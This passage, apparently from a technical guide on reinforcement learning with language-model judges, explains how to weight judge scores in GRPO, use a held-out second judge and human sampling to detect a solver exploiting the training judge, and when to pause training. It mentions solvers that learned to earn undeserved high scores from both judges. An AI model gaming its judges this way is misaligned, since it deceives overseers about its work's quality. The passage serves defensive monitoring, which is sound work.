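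If a correct answer earns 1 point and the judge can add at most 0.5, every wrong attempt scores lower than every right one. If the judge could add a full point, a wrong attempt that received all of it would tie with a right attempt that received none.

This protection disappears when every attempt fails. The outcome reward is then zero for the whole group, and only the judge's scores separate the attempts. Reducing the judge's weight then makes no difference in standard GRPO. If all the judge's scores are a tenth as large, so is their standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. Developers most want a judge's partial credit on hard problems, where the outcome reward does least to correct the judge's errors. If they leave out the division by the standard deviation, they can at least limit the judge's influence on these problems by reducing its weight.

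A second judge that is not used in training can reveal when the solver has begun to exploit the training judge. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 6 to 7 to 9 over three checkpoints, while the second judge's goes from 6 to 7 to 5. The developer should stop at the second checkpoint or return to it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this comparison would have exposed the solvers trained with non-reasoning judges, but not those that had learned to get undeserved high scores from both judges.

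The second judge should therefore come from a different model family than the first and, if possible, use different evidence, such as a reference solution or the results of running the code. A strong second judge adds little to the cost of training because it scores only a sample at each checkpoint.

People also need to check the solver's new work during training. They can label a sample as described in the previous section, but should take it from the latest checkpoint and include some of the highest-scoring attempts, because successful reward hacking gets high scores.

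A fairly small sample can reveal a large change. Suppose 10% of the steps that the judge accepted before training were wrong. At each checkpoint, two people label 50 newly accepted steps from separate attempts. If nothing has changed, about five should be wrong, and there is only about a 2% chance that ten or more will be. If ten or more are wrong, the developer should pause training, read the affected attempts and fix the judge before continuing. A sudden jump in the reward is also a good reason to stop and read some of the solver's work, even if both judges approve of it.
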